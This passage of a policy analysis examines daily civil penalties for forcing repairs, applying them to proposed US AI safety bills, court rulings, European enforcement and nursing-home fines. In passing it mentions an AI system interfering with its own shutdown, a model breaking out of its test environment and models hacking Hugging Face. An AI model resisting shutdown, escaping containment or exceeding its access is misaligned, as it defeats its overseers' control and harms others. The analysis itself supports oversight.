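| AI Kill Switch Act, general duties | Up to $2 million a day | No working shutdown mechanism, or a missing incident report | The mechanism works, or the company reports | Yes, if the flaw prevents a shutdown |
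| AI Kill Switch Act, orders | Up to $20 million a day | Disobeying an order after an incident | The company obeys | Only if the order requires a repair |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | At least $100,000 a day | Releasing a model without early NSA access, and not curing this within seven days of notice | The company withdraws the model or obtains the NSA's guidance | No |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million a day | Refusing federal testing, or deploying a system without taking part | The developer takes part | No |

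### Missing reports and skipped tests

Under the Risk Evaluation Act, a developer owes no penalty once it takes part in the tests and hands over the material the department requests. The department then gives it a formal report on the risks and develops recommendations for reducing them. The bill does not require the developer to reach any particular result or follow the recommendations, so a developer whose model did badly in every test could release it the next day without a penalty.

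The Secure A.I. Development Act has the same gap, because a company can ignore the NSA's security guidance without penalty once it receives it. The Act instead penalizes releasing a model without giving the NSA early access. The Attorney General must first give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access. If it does neither, it owes at least $100,000 for each day the model is available without the agency's "voluntary security guidance". The agency writes that guidance after testing the model, so a company that handed over its model late and kept selling it would go on owing money until the agency finished, however long that took.

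Penalties for missing reports address one problem in the DuPont case, where the EPA could not act because the company had withheld the evidence. Suppose a developer loses control of a model, someone is injured, and the developer waits 103 days to report it. Both the FRONTIER Act and New York's law allow 72 hours, so the report is 100 days late. The federal bill would allow a penalty of up to $100 million, and New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation. The federal penalty would give developers a strong reason to report promptly, but it would stop growing once the report arrives, even if the developer has not fixed the cause of the incident.

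### A repair that the developer only has to describe

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act deals more directly with fixing safety flaws. It covers developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each must hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to report at least every six months on whether the developer is keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

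Suppose the verifier finds that a model helps users build cyber weapons in five of every 100 attempts, and recommends a stronger filter. Three deadlines follow:

- Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendation.
- Within seven days of that answer, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Department of Commerce a summary that includes this opinion.

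The developer can owe up to $1 million a day if it misses one of its deadlines, refuses the verifier access to its systems, or materially misrepresents its response in the summary, for example by falsely claiming to have made a repair. But section 5 does not penalize a developer for openly refusing a repair. If the developer answers on time that it will do nothing because the filter would drive customers away, and passes on the verifier's opinion that this is inadequate, it owes nothing under that section.

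Under the bill, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it assessed turns out not to be acceptably safe, unless it recommended adequate corrections and the developer failed to make them. This exception protects the verifier when a developer refuses to make corrections, but the developer owes nothing for refusing.

A government lawyer might try to find a penalty for failing to make corrections in the subsection that requires developers to hire a verifier, which carries the daily penalty and mentions "corrective action obligations under this section". But nothing else in section 5 requires a developer to make corrections. Meta escaped Norway's daily fine because the law did not clearly provide for it, and an AI developer would surely make the same argument. The list of duties that carry the penalty also looks careless. It includes a subsection on state attorneys general that places no duty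 on developers, and omits one that requires developers to show federal officials the unredacted report.

A good reason not to penalise every refusal is that the verifier is a private organisation that can be wrong, and the bill makes it immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. If its recommendations were binding, a developer would have to adopt a bad one or pay a penalty, without any official having considered it. Having an official review the recommendation and turn it into an order with a deadline would be safer. The July bill lets the Department of Commerce demand a further assessment of whether a developer has made the recommended corrections, but the department can't order the corrections outside an emergency.

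### Promises in the developer's own framework

A developer might still owe a daily penalty for the same flaw under section 4. That section requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. If a developer commits in its framework to fixing any cyber-weapon flaw within 30 days, the penalty can start on day 31. An outside auditor must check compliance every year and describe any material deviation. The government might therefore learn of a broken commitment up to a year late, but it could still fine the developer for every day of that year, up to $365 million.

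The weakness is that the developer writes its own promise, and a framework that commits the developer only to "appropriate steps" would be much harder to break. The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements, which might include repair deadlines, but the bill specifies only the subjects those requirements must cover.

The developer can also rewrite its framework. It has to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but it doesn't need approval. If it missed its own 30-day deadline for repairs, it could extend the deadline to 90 days and stop the penalty from growing, provided the new framework met the federal minimum. It would still owe the amount already accrued.

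### Disobeyed orders

The highest daily rates are for disobeying government orders. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on new findings. A company that disobeys an order owes up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation is a crime.

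The Secretary can write the order so that it applies only while certain safeguards are missing. In the cyber-weapon example, the order could forbid the developer to offer its model until it had installed the stronger filter. Such an order works like one that closes part of an American mine, and the penalty of $10 million a day is meant to stop the developer from ignoring it. Developers would also find it harder to delay through litigation than under OSHA's rules. No court can review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary has issued a final one, and a lawsuit against the final order does not automatically suspend it.

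The bill is less clear about how urgent the danger must be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, that covers any catastrophic risk that exists today, even if a disaster is unlikely for years. A developer would argue that "imminent" limits the definition to urgent risks. If a court agreed, the Secretary could not use section 8 against a serious but less urgent flaw, and section 5 would not require the developer to fix it. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice would probably fall outside both sections under either reading, because it harms people one at a time.

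The AI Kill Switch Act allows an order only after an incident, such as unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage, or a system that interferes with its own shutdown or pursues a goal its developer did not intend. A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force. Once the company confirms that it has complied, the Department of Homeland Security must verify this by an audit, an inspection or similar means. The other three federal bills do not require officials to do this.

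This bill would also penalise one kind of flaw directly. A company that earns at least $500 million a year from systems that are very expensive to train would have to be able to shut those systems down. A company that lacked this ability could owe up to $2 million a day, even if nothing had gone wrong and it had received no order.

The bill exempts minor violations, and violations that result from a technical defect, if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery. As worded, a technical defect need not be minor. A company that fixes a broken shutdown mechanism on the 30th day owes nothing. If it takes one more day, the department could arguably penalize it for all 31 days, or up to $62 million. This gives the company a strong incentive to finish within 30 days but none to finish sooner. The exception also appears to cover emergency orders, so a company that could not shut down a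 dangerous system because of a technical defect might claim 30 days to fix it, even though speed matters most in an emergency.

### Fixed amounts and large revenues

None of the four federal bills ties its daily penalty to a company's revenue. The smallest developer covered by section 5 of the FRONTIER Act takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum penalty of $1 million a day for one violation is about 22% of its daily revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion, it is 1%. If a repair would cost that company 2% of its revenue, it saves $2 million for each day of delay and pays at most $1 million in penalties, unless the same flaw causes several violations. The EU's ceiling for a company of the same size is 5% of daily turnover. Even if Congress let the American penalties rise with inflation, as the EPA's do, they would shrink relative to a fast-growing company's revenue.

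The two Senate bills set a minimum penalty and no maximum. A minimum is more useful because it stops a court from imposing a token sum, while a maximum is a poor guide to what a company will pay, as DuPont's settlement showed. The government could still settle for less than the minimum, and companies could challenge a very large total as excessive. But the minimum of $100,000 a day is only 0.1% of the larger company's revenue in the example above, so the outcome would depend on how far above it a court was willing to go.

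### Supporters, critics and state law

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have mostly defended its disclosure rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, as saying the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules. His co-sponsor Scott Franklin stressed that it covers only a handful of companies. A July press release from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, another sponsor, quotes a supporter who cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment and argued that such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors". In a later release from Trahan's office, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy praised the bill's tighter deadlines and "new teeth". These arguments support penalising developers that don't disclose problems,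 but they do not cover what should happen when a developer reports a flaw and does not fix it.

In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations argued that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards, and that the government should set those standards instead of the companies. The organisations did not ask for daily penalties, but a government standard would be a firmer basis for them than a promise the developer wrote for itself.

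In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, even though employees may know about a flaw long before a verifier does. The bill lets members of the public report critical safety incidents in confidence, but this would not cover a known flaw that has not yet led to such an incident.

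Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed an earlier draft from June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Much of the public argument has been about whether federal law should override state law, rather than the penalties.

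If companies contest the penalties, they may well repeat Microsoft's complaint that it could not meet requirements nobody had clearly defined. The complaint would have some merit against section 5, which treats a model as acceptably safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model meets that standard.

The July bill would still stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws in California and New York, and a similar one in Illinois, as targets. The bill's penalties for a long violation would be much higher than those under the state laws, and state attorneys general could sue for the federal penalties. But large developers would have at least a year to publish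 their frameworks, while the ban on state rules has no separate starting date and would presumably apply at once. If the ban covers existing laws, as the summary suggests, a developer that ignored its framework during that year might owe no state or federal penalty.

### Progress in Congress

Six House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on the other House bill the same day. That bill's sponsors, also from both parties, cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it (*Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, Law360).

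In late August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, was pressing for a September committee session on the bill and for new rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

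The Senate was further behind. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that talks between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The new text could close the gap in section 5 by letting officials order a correction and making failure to comply a violation that carries the daily penalty. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

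## Legal limits on penalties that keep growing

If Congress passes a daily penalty for AI developers, the first company to face it will probably go to court. One of its arguments, more than a century old, will be that a penalty that grows during a legal challenge may make losing so expensive that a company obeys an order a court would have struck down. But if the penalty stops growing during the case, any company can postpone repairs by suing.

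### Railway rates in Minnesota

In 1907 Minnesota set maximum railway rates. Each ticket sold above the legal fare was a separate felony, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both. To challenge the rates as unconstitutionally low, the Northern Pacific Railway needed an employee willing to break the law and risk prison. Its shareholders sued instead, and a federal court ordered the state's attorney general, Edward Young, not to enforce the rates.

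In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the penalties were unconstitutional whether or not the rates were too low. It reasoned that fines large enough to scare a company away from the courts have the same effect as a law forbidding it to sue. The Court also held that a federal court could suspend enforcement while it examined the rates.

The Supreme Court limited its ruling in two ways. It quoted an earlier opinion that the question would be very different if heavy penalties applied only after a final decision that the law was valid. It also distinguished ordinary laws from those whose validity depends on complicated technical facts, such as whether a railway can earn a return at a given fare. An order to repair an AI system may well depend on such facts, for example whether a 5% failure rate is acceptable. A developer would then have a fairly strong claim to a hearing before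 the penalties become ruinous.

### Two disputes with the EPA

Michael and Chantell Sackett owned two thirds of an acre near a lake in Idaho and filled in part of it to build a house. The EPA decided that the lot contained protected wetlands and ordered them to restore the lot. They asked for a hearing, and the agency refused. By the government's account, they could owe up to $75,000 a day, half for the violation and half for disobeying the order, which could have reached $3 million after 40 days. They could not make the EPA sue, so they had no way to get a ruling while the potential penalty grew.

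In *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the couple could sue at once. They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge an agency's final decisions, and did not decide whether the Constitution required the same result. Justice Ginsburg added that the ruling covered only challenges to the EPA's authority over the land, and left open whether the Sacketts could contest the order's terms. An AI developer could face the same distinction between arguing that a law does not cover its model and arguing that the required repair goes too far.

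The decision let the Sacketts challenge the order in court but did not suspend the penalty. They did not win until 2023, when the Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act did not cover their land. Their case shows a practical objection to penalties that grow during a challenge. If the Sacketts had complied to avoid the penalty, they would have obeyed an order the EPA had no power to issue.

General Electric (GE) was less successful in challenging EPA orders to clean up hazardous waste. The law expressly bars companies from suing over these orders immediately. A company can do the work and then ask for its money back, or refuse and wait for the EPA to sue. Refusing risks penalties of $37,500 a day for up to six years, or about $82 million. If the EPA cleans up the site itself, the company can also owe damages of up to three times the cost. GE, which had received at least 68 such orders,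 argued that nobody could afford to refuse.

Tatel (2010), writing for a unanimous federal appeals court in *General Electric Company v. Lisa Perez Jackson*, rejected that argument. A company that refuses to obey an order can present its whole defence to a judge before paying anything. The judge can impose fines only after finding that the order was proper and that the company wilfully disobeyed it "without sufficient cause", and even then may choose not to fine the company. GE also complained that an order immediately hurts its share price and borrowing costs, but the court held that the Constitution does not protect a company against the market's reaction.

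GE's expert had found that 75 of the 1,638 most recent recipients of orders (4.6%) refused to comply. GE's supporters saw this low rate as proof of coercion. Tatel replied that companies may comply because they think the orders are generally accurate. The figure is consistent with both explanations, and telling them apart would require knowing how many of the orders that companies obeyed would have failed in court.

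The "sufficient cause" defence makes the system fairer but weakens the penalty. The AI developer in the earlier example gains €51,500 from each day of delay and expects to pay €80,000 in penalties. If it thinks there is more than a 36% chance that a judge will uphold the order but excuse the delay, it can expect to profit by waiting. A large company with good lawyers can often find a reasonable argument, especially under a new law that no court has interpreted.

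### The right to a jury

American agencies face a separate limit when they impose penalties themselves. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases in federal court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not fine people for securities fraud through its in-house process. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court reasoned that civil penalties are a form of punishment, which courts with juries historically imposed, and that securities fraud closely resembles the fraud that such courts have always tried. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor warned that the decision could threaten more than 200 laws.

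The next major case concerned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled eight to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* that the FCC can issue such orders without a jury because they do not oblige anyone to pay. If a company ignores an order, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and must prove the whole case to a jury without relying on the FCC's findings. Until the company pays or loses in court, it owes no interest or penalty for non-payment, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid order against it. The SEC, by contrast, could take its fines out of people's wages.

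An agency could therefore calculate a daily penalty and demand it, but under this model the developer would owe nothing until the government won a trial. The features that made the FCC's orders lawful also make such orders a weak incentive. In the earlier example, paying five years late and without interest cuts the expected cost of a day's delay to about €46,000, which is less than the developer gains from it. A legislature could compensate with a higher daily rate. It should also be able to let the penalty keep growing while the flaw remains, because that penalises the violation rather than the refusal to pay.

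Agencies may still be able to impose some penalties without a jury. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court let OSHA do so because Congress had created new safety duties unknown to the common law. *Jarkesy* narrowed that exception but did not abolish it. A fine for failing to file a safety report seems to fit the exception, because the duty to file is new. Knowingly leaving a dangerous product unrepaired looks more like negligence, which juries have judged for centuries, so an agency might find it easier to fine a developer for the missing report than for the flaw itself.

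There are other ways to reconcile daily penalties with the Seventh Amendment. The Congressional Research Service suggests letting a company choose between the agency's process and a federal court, and giving agencies their own power to sue so that they do not depend on the Justice Department's priorities. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a jury decides whether the defendant is liable, but a judge can set the amount. An agency can also ask a judge to order the repair and enforce the order with daily fines for civil contempt, which do not require a jury. The Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, so Texas's own jury rules apply to daily penalties under its law.

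### When the total is too large

The US Constitution also forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Supreme Court did not allow this because the amount was grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. The Court has never settled whether the ban protects companies, but they can argue that an extreme penalty violates due process.

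It's unclear how this test applies to a penalty that accrues. The government can argue that each day's amount is modest and that the company chose the number of days. The company will argue that the court should judge the total. At $1 million a day, a report filed a year late would cost a developer $365 million, and a court could well find that excessive if the delay harmed nobody. The same total would be easier to defend if the developer had spent the year selling a model that it knew could help people build weapons.

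European judges ask whether a penalty is suitable for its purpose and no heavier than that purpose requires. In *Commission v France*, the fisheries case, the European Court of Justice considered how long the breach had lasted, how serious it was and how much France could afford. This approach suits a penalty meant to force a repair. The rate has to exceed the developer's gain from delay, but a rate 100 times the gain would be hard to justify. The authority needs some evidence of that gain. European judges can also correct the sum, as they did when they cut Microsoft's penalty by €39 million, so an authority that asks for too much may still collect part of it.

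A penalty larger than a company can pay also gives it little reason to fix the flaw. Suppose a court sets a penalty of €100,000 a day and doubles the rate every week. The total reaches about €2.9 billion after 12 weeks and passes the world's annual output, roughly €100 trillion, in the 28th week. Long before then, the company owes more than the authority could ever seize, so further doubling costs it nothing, and repair saves it no money unless the authority offers to cancel the debt in return. When a penalty reaches an ordinary cap, the authority can issue a new order with a new penalty, but a company that already owes more than everything it has in the country can ignore the new one as well.

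### What happens to the penalty during a challenge

Lawmakers have three main answers to the objection in *Ex parte Young*. They can suspend the penalty until the case ends, let it grow but cancel or refund it if the company wins, or require a hearing so early that little accrues. The table applies each answer to the developer that gains €51,500 a day and faces a penalty of €100,000 a day. It shows what the developer can expect to gain or lose by leaving the flaw in place during the case instead of repairing it at once. The figures exclude legal fees and discounting.

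| Treatment of the penalty | No chance of winning | 60% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended for a two-year case | Gains €37.6 million | Gains €37.6 million |
| Accrues for two years, cancelled if the company wins | Loses €35.4 million | Gains €8.4 million |
| Suspended, with a ruling in 30 days | Gains €1.5 million | Gains €1.5 million |
| Accrues, with a ruling in 30 days | Loses €1.5 million | Gains €0.3 million |

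An automatic stay removes a company's incentive to fix a flaw for as long as the case lasts, even if its challenge is hopeless. Employers who contest an OSHA citation get much the same benefit. Courts can reduce this problem by granting a stay only to companies that seem likely to win.

Accrual with cancellation still pushes companies with weak cases to comply. In the example, the developer gains from delay only if it has at least a 48.5% chance of winning. But a small firm might not survive a €73 million loss, so it may give in even when it is probably right, which is the problem the justices saw in 1908. A developer that makes the repair and then wins its case has also paid for a repair it did not owe. The waste-cleanup law lets companies in this position claim their costs back. Compensating an AI developer for revenue lost by restricting its chatbot would be much harder, because nobody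 knows exactly what the chatbot would have earned.

A stricter version makes the company pay before it can contest the penalty. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1982), Congress required surface-mine operators to pay a penalty before they could have a hearing on it, apparently because the government had struggled to collect fines under an earlier coal-mine law. Mine operators argued that the rule denied them due process. Prepayment removes the advantage of paying late, but a company that wins its case must be certain of a refund. AT&T and Verizon paid the FCC because they thought an appeals court would not hear them otherwise. They then learned that they had never been obliged to pay, and the Supreme Court left open whether they could get the money back. Justice Thomas dissented because he would have given them another chance to insist on a trial.

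A fast hearing reduces the harm from either kind of mistake. In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), the Supreme Court accepted daily penalties for mines partly because operators could ask for a quick hearing and temporary relief, and had to pay only after full review. The company, a large Wyoming mine operator, had refused since 1990 to post a notice naming two union officials as its miners' safety representatives. In March 1992, a court ordered MSHA to stop enforcing the rule, and the notice was still not up when the Supreme Court ruled.

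*Secretary of Labor v. Thunder Basin Coal Company* (Marks and Riley, 1997) reports that MSHA cited the company on 22 February 1994 and began charging $2,000 a day on 27 March, two days after a judge had refused temporary relief. The mine-safety review commission upheld that refusal on 8 April, and the company posted the notice that day, having accrued $26,000 in daily penalties. A judge later cut this to $1,300, but the commission set his figure aside and sent the case back for a new assessment. These sums were too small to worry a large coal company, so the quick refusal of relief probably did more than the penalties to make it comply. The company kept contesting the citation and lost in 1995, but the notice was up in the meantime.

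Posting a notice costs almost nothing, and the legal question was simple. But a dispute over whether an AI system's safeguards are adequate might need weeks of testing and expert evidence, and a judge who has to rule in 30 days will make more mistakes. Users remain exposed to the flaw if the judge wrongly suspends the penalty, and the developer may have to withdraw a lawful product until the full case is over if the judge wrongly refuses to suspend it.

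## What separated repair from payment across the cases

Thunder Basin posted its notice 13 days into a penalty of $2,000 a day, while Microsoft held out for 22 months against a daily penalty roughly a thousand times as large. The table compares these two cases with the others. The percentages are shares of each company's worldwide revenue.

| Case | Daily penalty as a share of daily revenue | Cap | What stopped the penalty growing | Who checked the repair | Did a challenge delay the penalty? | Other pressure | Did the violation end? |
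|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, unreported risks | Under 0.1% at the legal maximum | None | The alleged withholding ended in 2001 | Nobody, since the EPA did not know of it | No | Lawsuits | After almost 20 years |
| High-priority air polluters | Not known; about $88 a day on average | Normally $472,901 without a court case | The plant resolves every violation | Inspectors | Not known | More inspections, bad publicity | For about half, a quarter after investing |
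| OSHA's daily charge | Varies; up to $16,550 a day | Normally 30 days | Repair, or the 30th day | Usually the employer itself | Yes | Repeat penalties | Not known |
| US mines facing closure | Up to 100%, through lost output | None | Repair | Mine inspectors | No | Fines | Usually, but severe violations often recurred |
| Thunder Basin | Not known, but small | None reported | The company posted the notice | MSHA | Yes, until 1994 | Defeat in the Supreme Court | Yes, within 13 days |
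| Meta in Norway | 0.03% | NOK 82 million | The order expired | Datatilsynet | No | A ban across Europe | In part; Meta adopted another disputed practice |
| Clearview in France | Over 100% if it earned less than €36.5 million a year | None reported | CNIL made one demand, worth 52 days | Nobody; Clearview sent no proof | No | Little in Europe | Very probably not |
| Apple's dating-app terms | 0.07% | €50 million | The cap | ACM | Only for the commission | Threat of a second order | Payment terms after five months; commission no |
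| Microsoft | About 2% | None | The Commission accepted the documentation and prices | Outside experts and a trustee | No | Defeat in its main court case | After 22 months |
| Apple under the Digital Markets Act | Up to 5%, threatened only | None | It never started | European Commission | No | €500 million fine | New terms by the deadline; talks continued |
| Grok in the Netherlands | Not known; €300,000 a day | €30 million for three companies | Compliance, or 100 days of violation | Offlimits | No | Investigations, new laws | Not known |

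### The size of the penalty

Among the companies that owed penalties under European orders, those with the heaviest penalties for their size went longest without complying. Meta changed its advertising in under three months, Apple took five months and Microsoft took 22. Clearview, which may have owed more each day than it earned, very probably never complied. This pattern doesn't show that large penalties delay repair, because authorities may charge more when they expect resistance, and companies resist more when an order threatens something valuable. Still, a penalty's size relative to revenue is a poor guide to whether it will work.

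It is more useful to compare a penalty with what the company gains by delaying. The EPA's penalty fell far short of what DuPont had saved, and Apple and Microsoft may well have made money by waiting. Apple moved faster when it faced a much larger penalty under the Digital Markets Act. In the simulation by Blundell and colleagues, plants with expensive repairs also put them off when fines did not escalate.

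Two cases count against the explanation that the size of the penalty determined whether companies complied. Clearview ignored a heavy penalty, and Thunder Basin gave in over a trivial one after refusing for four years. The explanation is also hard to refute, because nobody measured what any company stood to gain before setting the penalty. If a company holds out, one can always conclude that it had more to gain than anyone thought.

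### Collection, clarity and lost business

Clearview's behaviour makes sense if it never expected to pay. But Apple and Microsoft held out even though they were certain to pay whatever they finally owed. Inspectors could close American mines, and mine operators corrected nearly all violations but did not fully pay many of the penalties. Certainty of collection therefore seems to matter most when money is the only pressure, but even then it is not enough to ensure that violations are corrected.

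The clarity of an order seems to influence what a company repairs more than whether it repairs anything. Clarity does help to explain Thunder Basin, where the required notice was either posted or not, while Microsoft and the Commission spent years disagreeing about what counted as complete documentation. But changing a percentage is about as clear a repair as an authority could ask for, and Apple had not changed its commission more than four years after the order. No penalty was accruing for it, however. Clearview also knew what France wanted, even if finding every French face would have been difficult. Meta's order was precise about the legal basis for tracking, and that is what Meta changed.

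The threat of lost business seems to best explain the fastest responses, which came from the Tennessee mine that MSHA shut over an unpaid fine and from Meta once it faced a ban across Europe. Clearview had no European sales to lose. But such a threat is not necessary, since Microsoft and Apple made changes without any threat of exclusion from the market. It also does not guarantee a lasting repair, because one of Ralph Napier's mines had more violations after a closure.

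No single factor explains every case. The threat of lost business best explains how quickly companies made repairs, but it requires that the company have business within the authority's reach, and someone still has to check that the repair lasts.

### Daily and single fines in American nursing homes

The cases in the table differ in law, industry and period. American nursing homes allow a closer comparison, because one regulator has used both daily and single fines under the same rules and has changed which it prefers several times. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, works with state agencies that inspect each home every nine to 15 months and after complaints. CMS can fine a home for each day it breaks the rules, or once per instance. In *Just a Slap on the Wrist?*, Schumacher (2026) counted 5,767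 per-day fines in 2023, with an average total of $30,720 each, and 2,635 per-instance fines, averaging $10,170.

Getting nursing homes to fix violations for good has been a problem for decades. *Nursing Homes* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, noted that in the late 1990s regulators often withdrew sanctions before they took effect, because homes had a grace period to correct violations. CMS then introduced immediate sanctions for homes that repeatedly harmed residents. These seem to have brought only temporary compliance at some of the homes, as GAO told Congress in 2007. According to the medical news site MDedge, the same review found that the median fine was $350 to $500 a day when the law allowed $3,000, and that homes did not have to pay until they had exhausted their appeals.

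In 2014 the Obama administration told officials to favour daily fines for nursing homes. By 2016 officials used daily fines in two thirds of cases, and the average total was $61,000, according to KFF Health News' *Nursing Home Fines Drop As Trump Administration Heeds Industry Complaints*. Some totals were much higher. KFF Health News reports that an Illinois home failed to treat a wound around a patient's implanted pain pump, and the patient died. CMS charged the home $10,091 a day for 28 days, from when the home noticed the problem until supervisors had retrained the nurses. The maximum for a one-time fine was $20,965.

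Nursing home owners objected that CMS was backdating the daily fines. If two homes began the same violation in February, the one inspected in April owed twice as much as the one inspected in March. CMS accepted that the timing of an inspection sometimes affected the fine more than the seriousness of the violation did.

### What the 2017 change removed

CMS responded in July 2017 with *Revision of Civil Money Penalty (CMP) Policies and CMP Analytic Tool*, which made a single fine the default for violations that had begun before the inspection, with exceptions for serious harm, abuse and persistent violations. The daily fine remained the default for violations that inspectors found during their visit and that continued afterwards, though officials could make exceptions for homes with good records.

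So the memo mainly cut the backdated part of the penalty and largely kept the part that rewards a quick repair after discovery. The backdated part can encourage homes to fix problems before anyone finds them, but like any charge that has already accrued, it can't speed up a repair once inspectors have arrived.

A single fine can exceed the total of daily fines when a home fixes the problem quickly. For an isolated case of actual harm, the memo's starting amounts were $505 a day or $10,000 per instance, so a home that made the repair within 19 days paid less under the daily rate. For an isolated violation that put residents in immediate danger and harmed someone, the amounts were $6,394 a day or $17,000 per instance, and the daily fines exceeded the single fine on the third day.

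KFF Health News found that the average fine fell from $41,260 in 2016 to $28,405 in the year from April 2017, while fines became 28% more frequent. CMS cautioned against comparing the averages, because a policy from the end of the Obama years had added many small fines by requiring a penalty whenever a violation harmed a resident. This probably explains part of the fall, but fines for violations that put residents in immediate danger also fell, by 18% on average. The memo can't have caused the whole change, since it took effect more than three months into the period.

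The average total that a fined nursing home owed in a year fell from $50,185 in 2016 to $40,614 in 2017, then rose to $43,495 in 2019, according to Schumacher's *The effect of civil money penalties on the financial performance* (2026), which gives the amounts in 2019 dollars. The shift towards single fines continued, and they brought in more than eight times as much in 2020 as in 2016, while daily fines dropped substantially, according to Skilled Nursing News' *SNFs Seeing More Fines From CMS, But Penalties Are Less Costly* (2021).

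In 2021 CMS withdrew the memo and regained the discretion to impose daily fines for earlier violations. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Skilled Nursing Facility Prospective Payment System Final Rule* (2024) went further by allowing both kinds of fine after the same inspection. Its *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Chapters 5 and 7* (2026) applied the expanded fines to enforcement cases that began on or after 31 March 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the combination works better.

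### Whether homes corrected the violations

*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) is the most informative study. It followed nursing homes after 14 kinds of citation from 2017 to 2019 and compared them with homes never cited for the same violation. After a citation for not having a registered nurse on duty for eight hours a day, the likelihood of a violation fell by more than 40%, and the improvement lasted at least two years. Citations over vaccination policies and missing social workers also worked. A citation for not having "enough nurses" had no detectable effect on nurses' hours.

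Chen and Dillender noticed that the citations that worked tended to have precise criteria or larger likely fines. Citations for pressure ulcers also seem to have reduced the problem, despite vaguer criteria, and they concerned serious harm, which brings higher fines. This is better evidence that clarity matters than anything in the table, because the inspectors, the industry and the period are the same. But it rests on only 14 kinds of citation, which the researchers sorted after seeing which ones worked. They also had no data on the fine for each citation, so they inferred it from how severe and widespread the violation was. Compliance with a precise rule is also easier to measure, so researchers are more likely to detect an improvement.

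In the same study, nurses' hours rose by 8% on the day before an inspection ended, then dropped to slightly below normal the day after the inspection, so conditions during a visit can be a poor guide to usual care. The improvements that followed the successful citations were more than a temporary rise of this kind, because they remained when the researchers left out the weeks around inspections. Citations did not improve care at other homes nearby, whereas fines on paper mills had a strong effect on other mills in the state.

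For many violations, nobody can be sure that a repair took place. The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, reviewed nine state agencies and found that seven did not always verify corrections and lacked adequate evidence of them for 326 of 700 sampled violations. A daily fine ends when the nursing home is back in compliance, so if a state agency accepts a correction that never happened, the fine stops while the violation continues.

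The size of the fines is as hard to judge here as in the table. Schumacher found that the year's penalties came to less than 0.25% of revenue from patients for more than half of the homes that CMS fined in 2023. Fines that small can still be large relative to profit, since the average home in his study of 2012 to 2019 kept only 0.2% of its revenue as profit. In the same study, fines worth less than a day's expenses, or at most 0.27% of a year's, were associated with a drop in profit margin of 0.86 percentage points. The fine alone can't account for a drop three times its size. The home may have spent money on repairs or lost residents, or it may have been in trouble already, which would explain both the fine and the lower profit.

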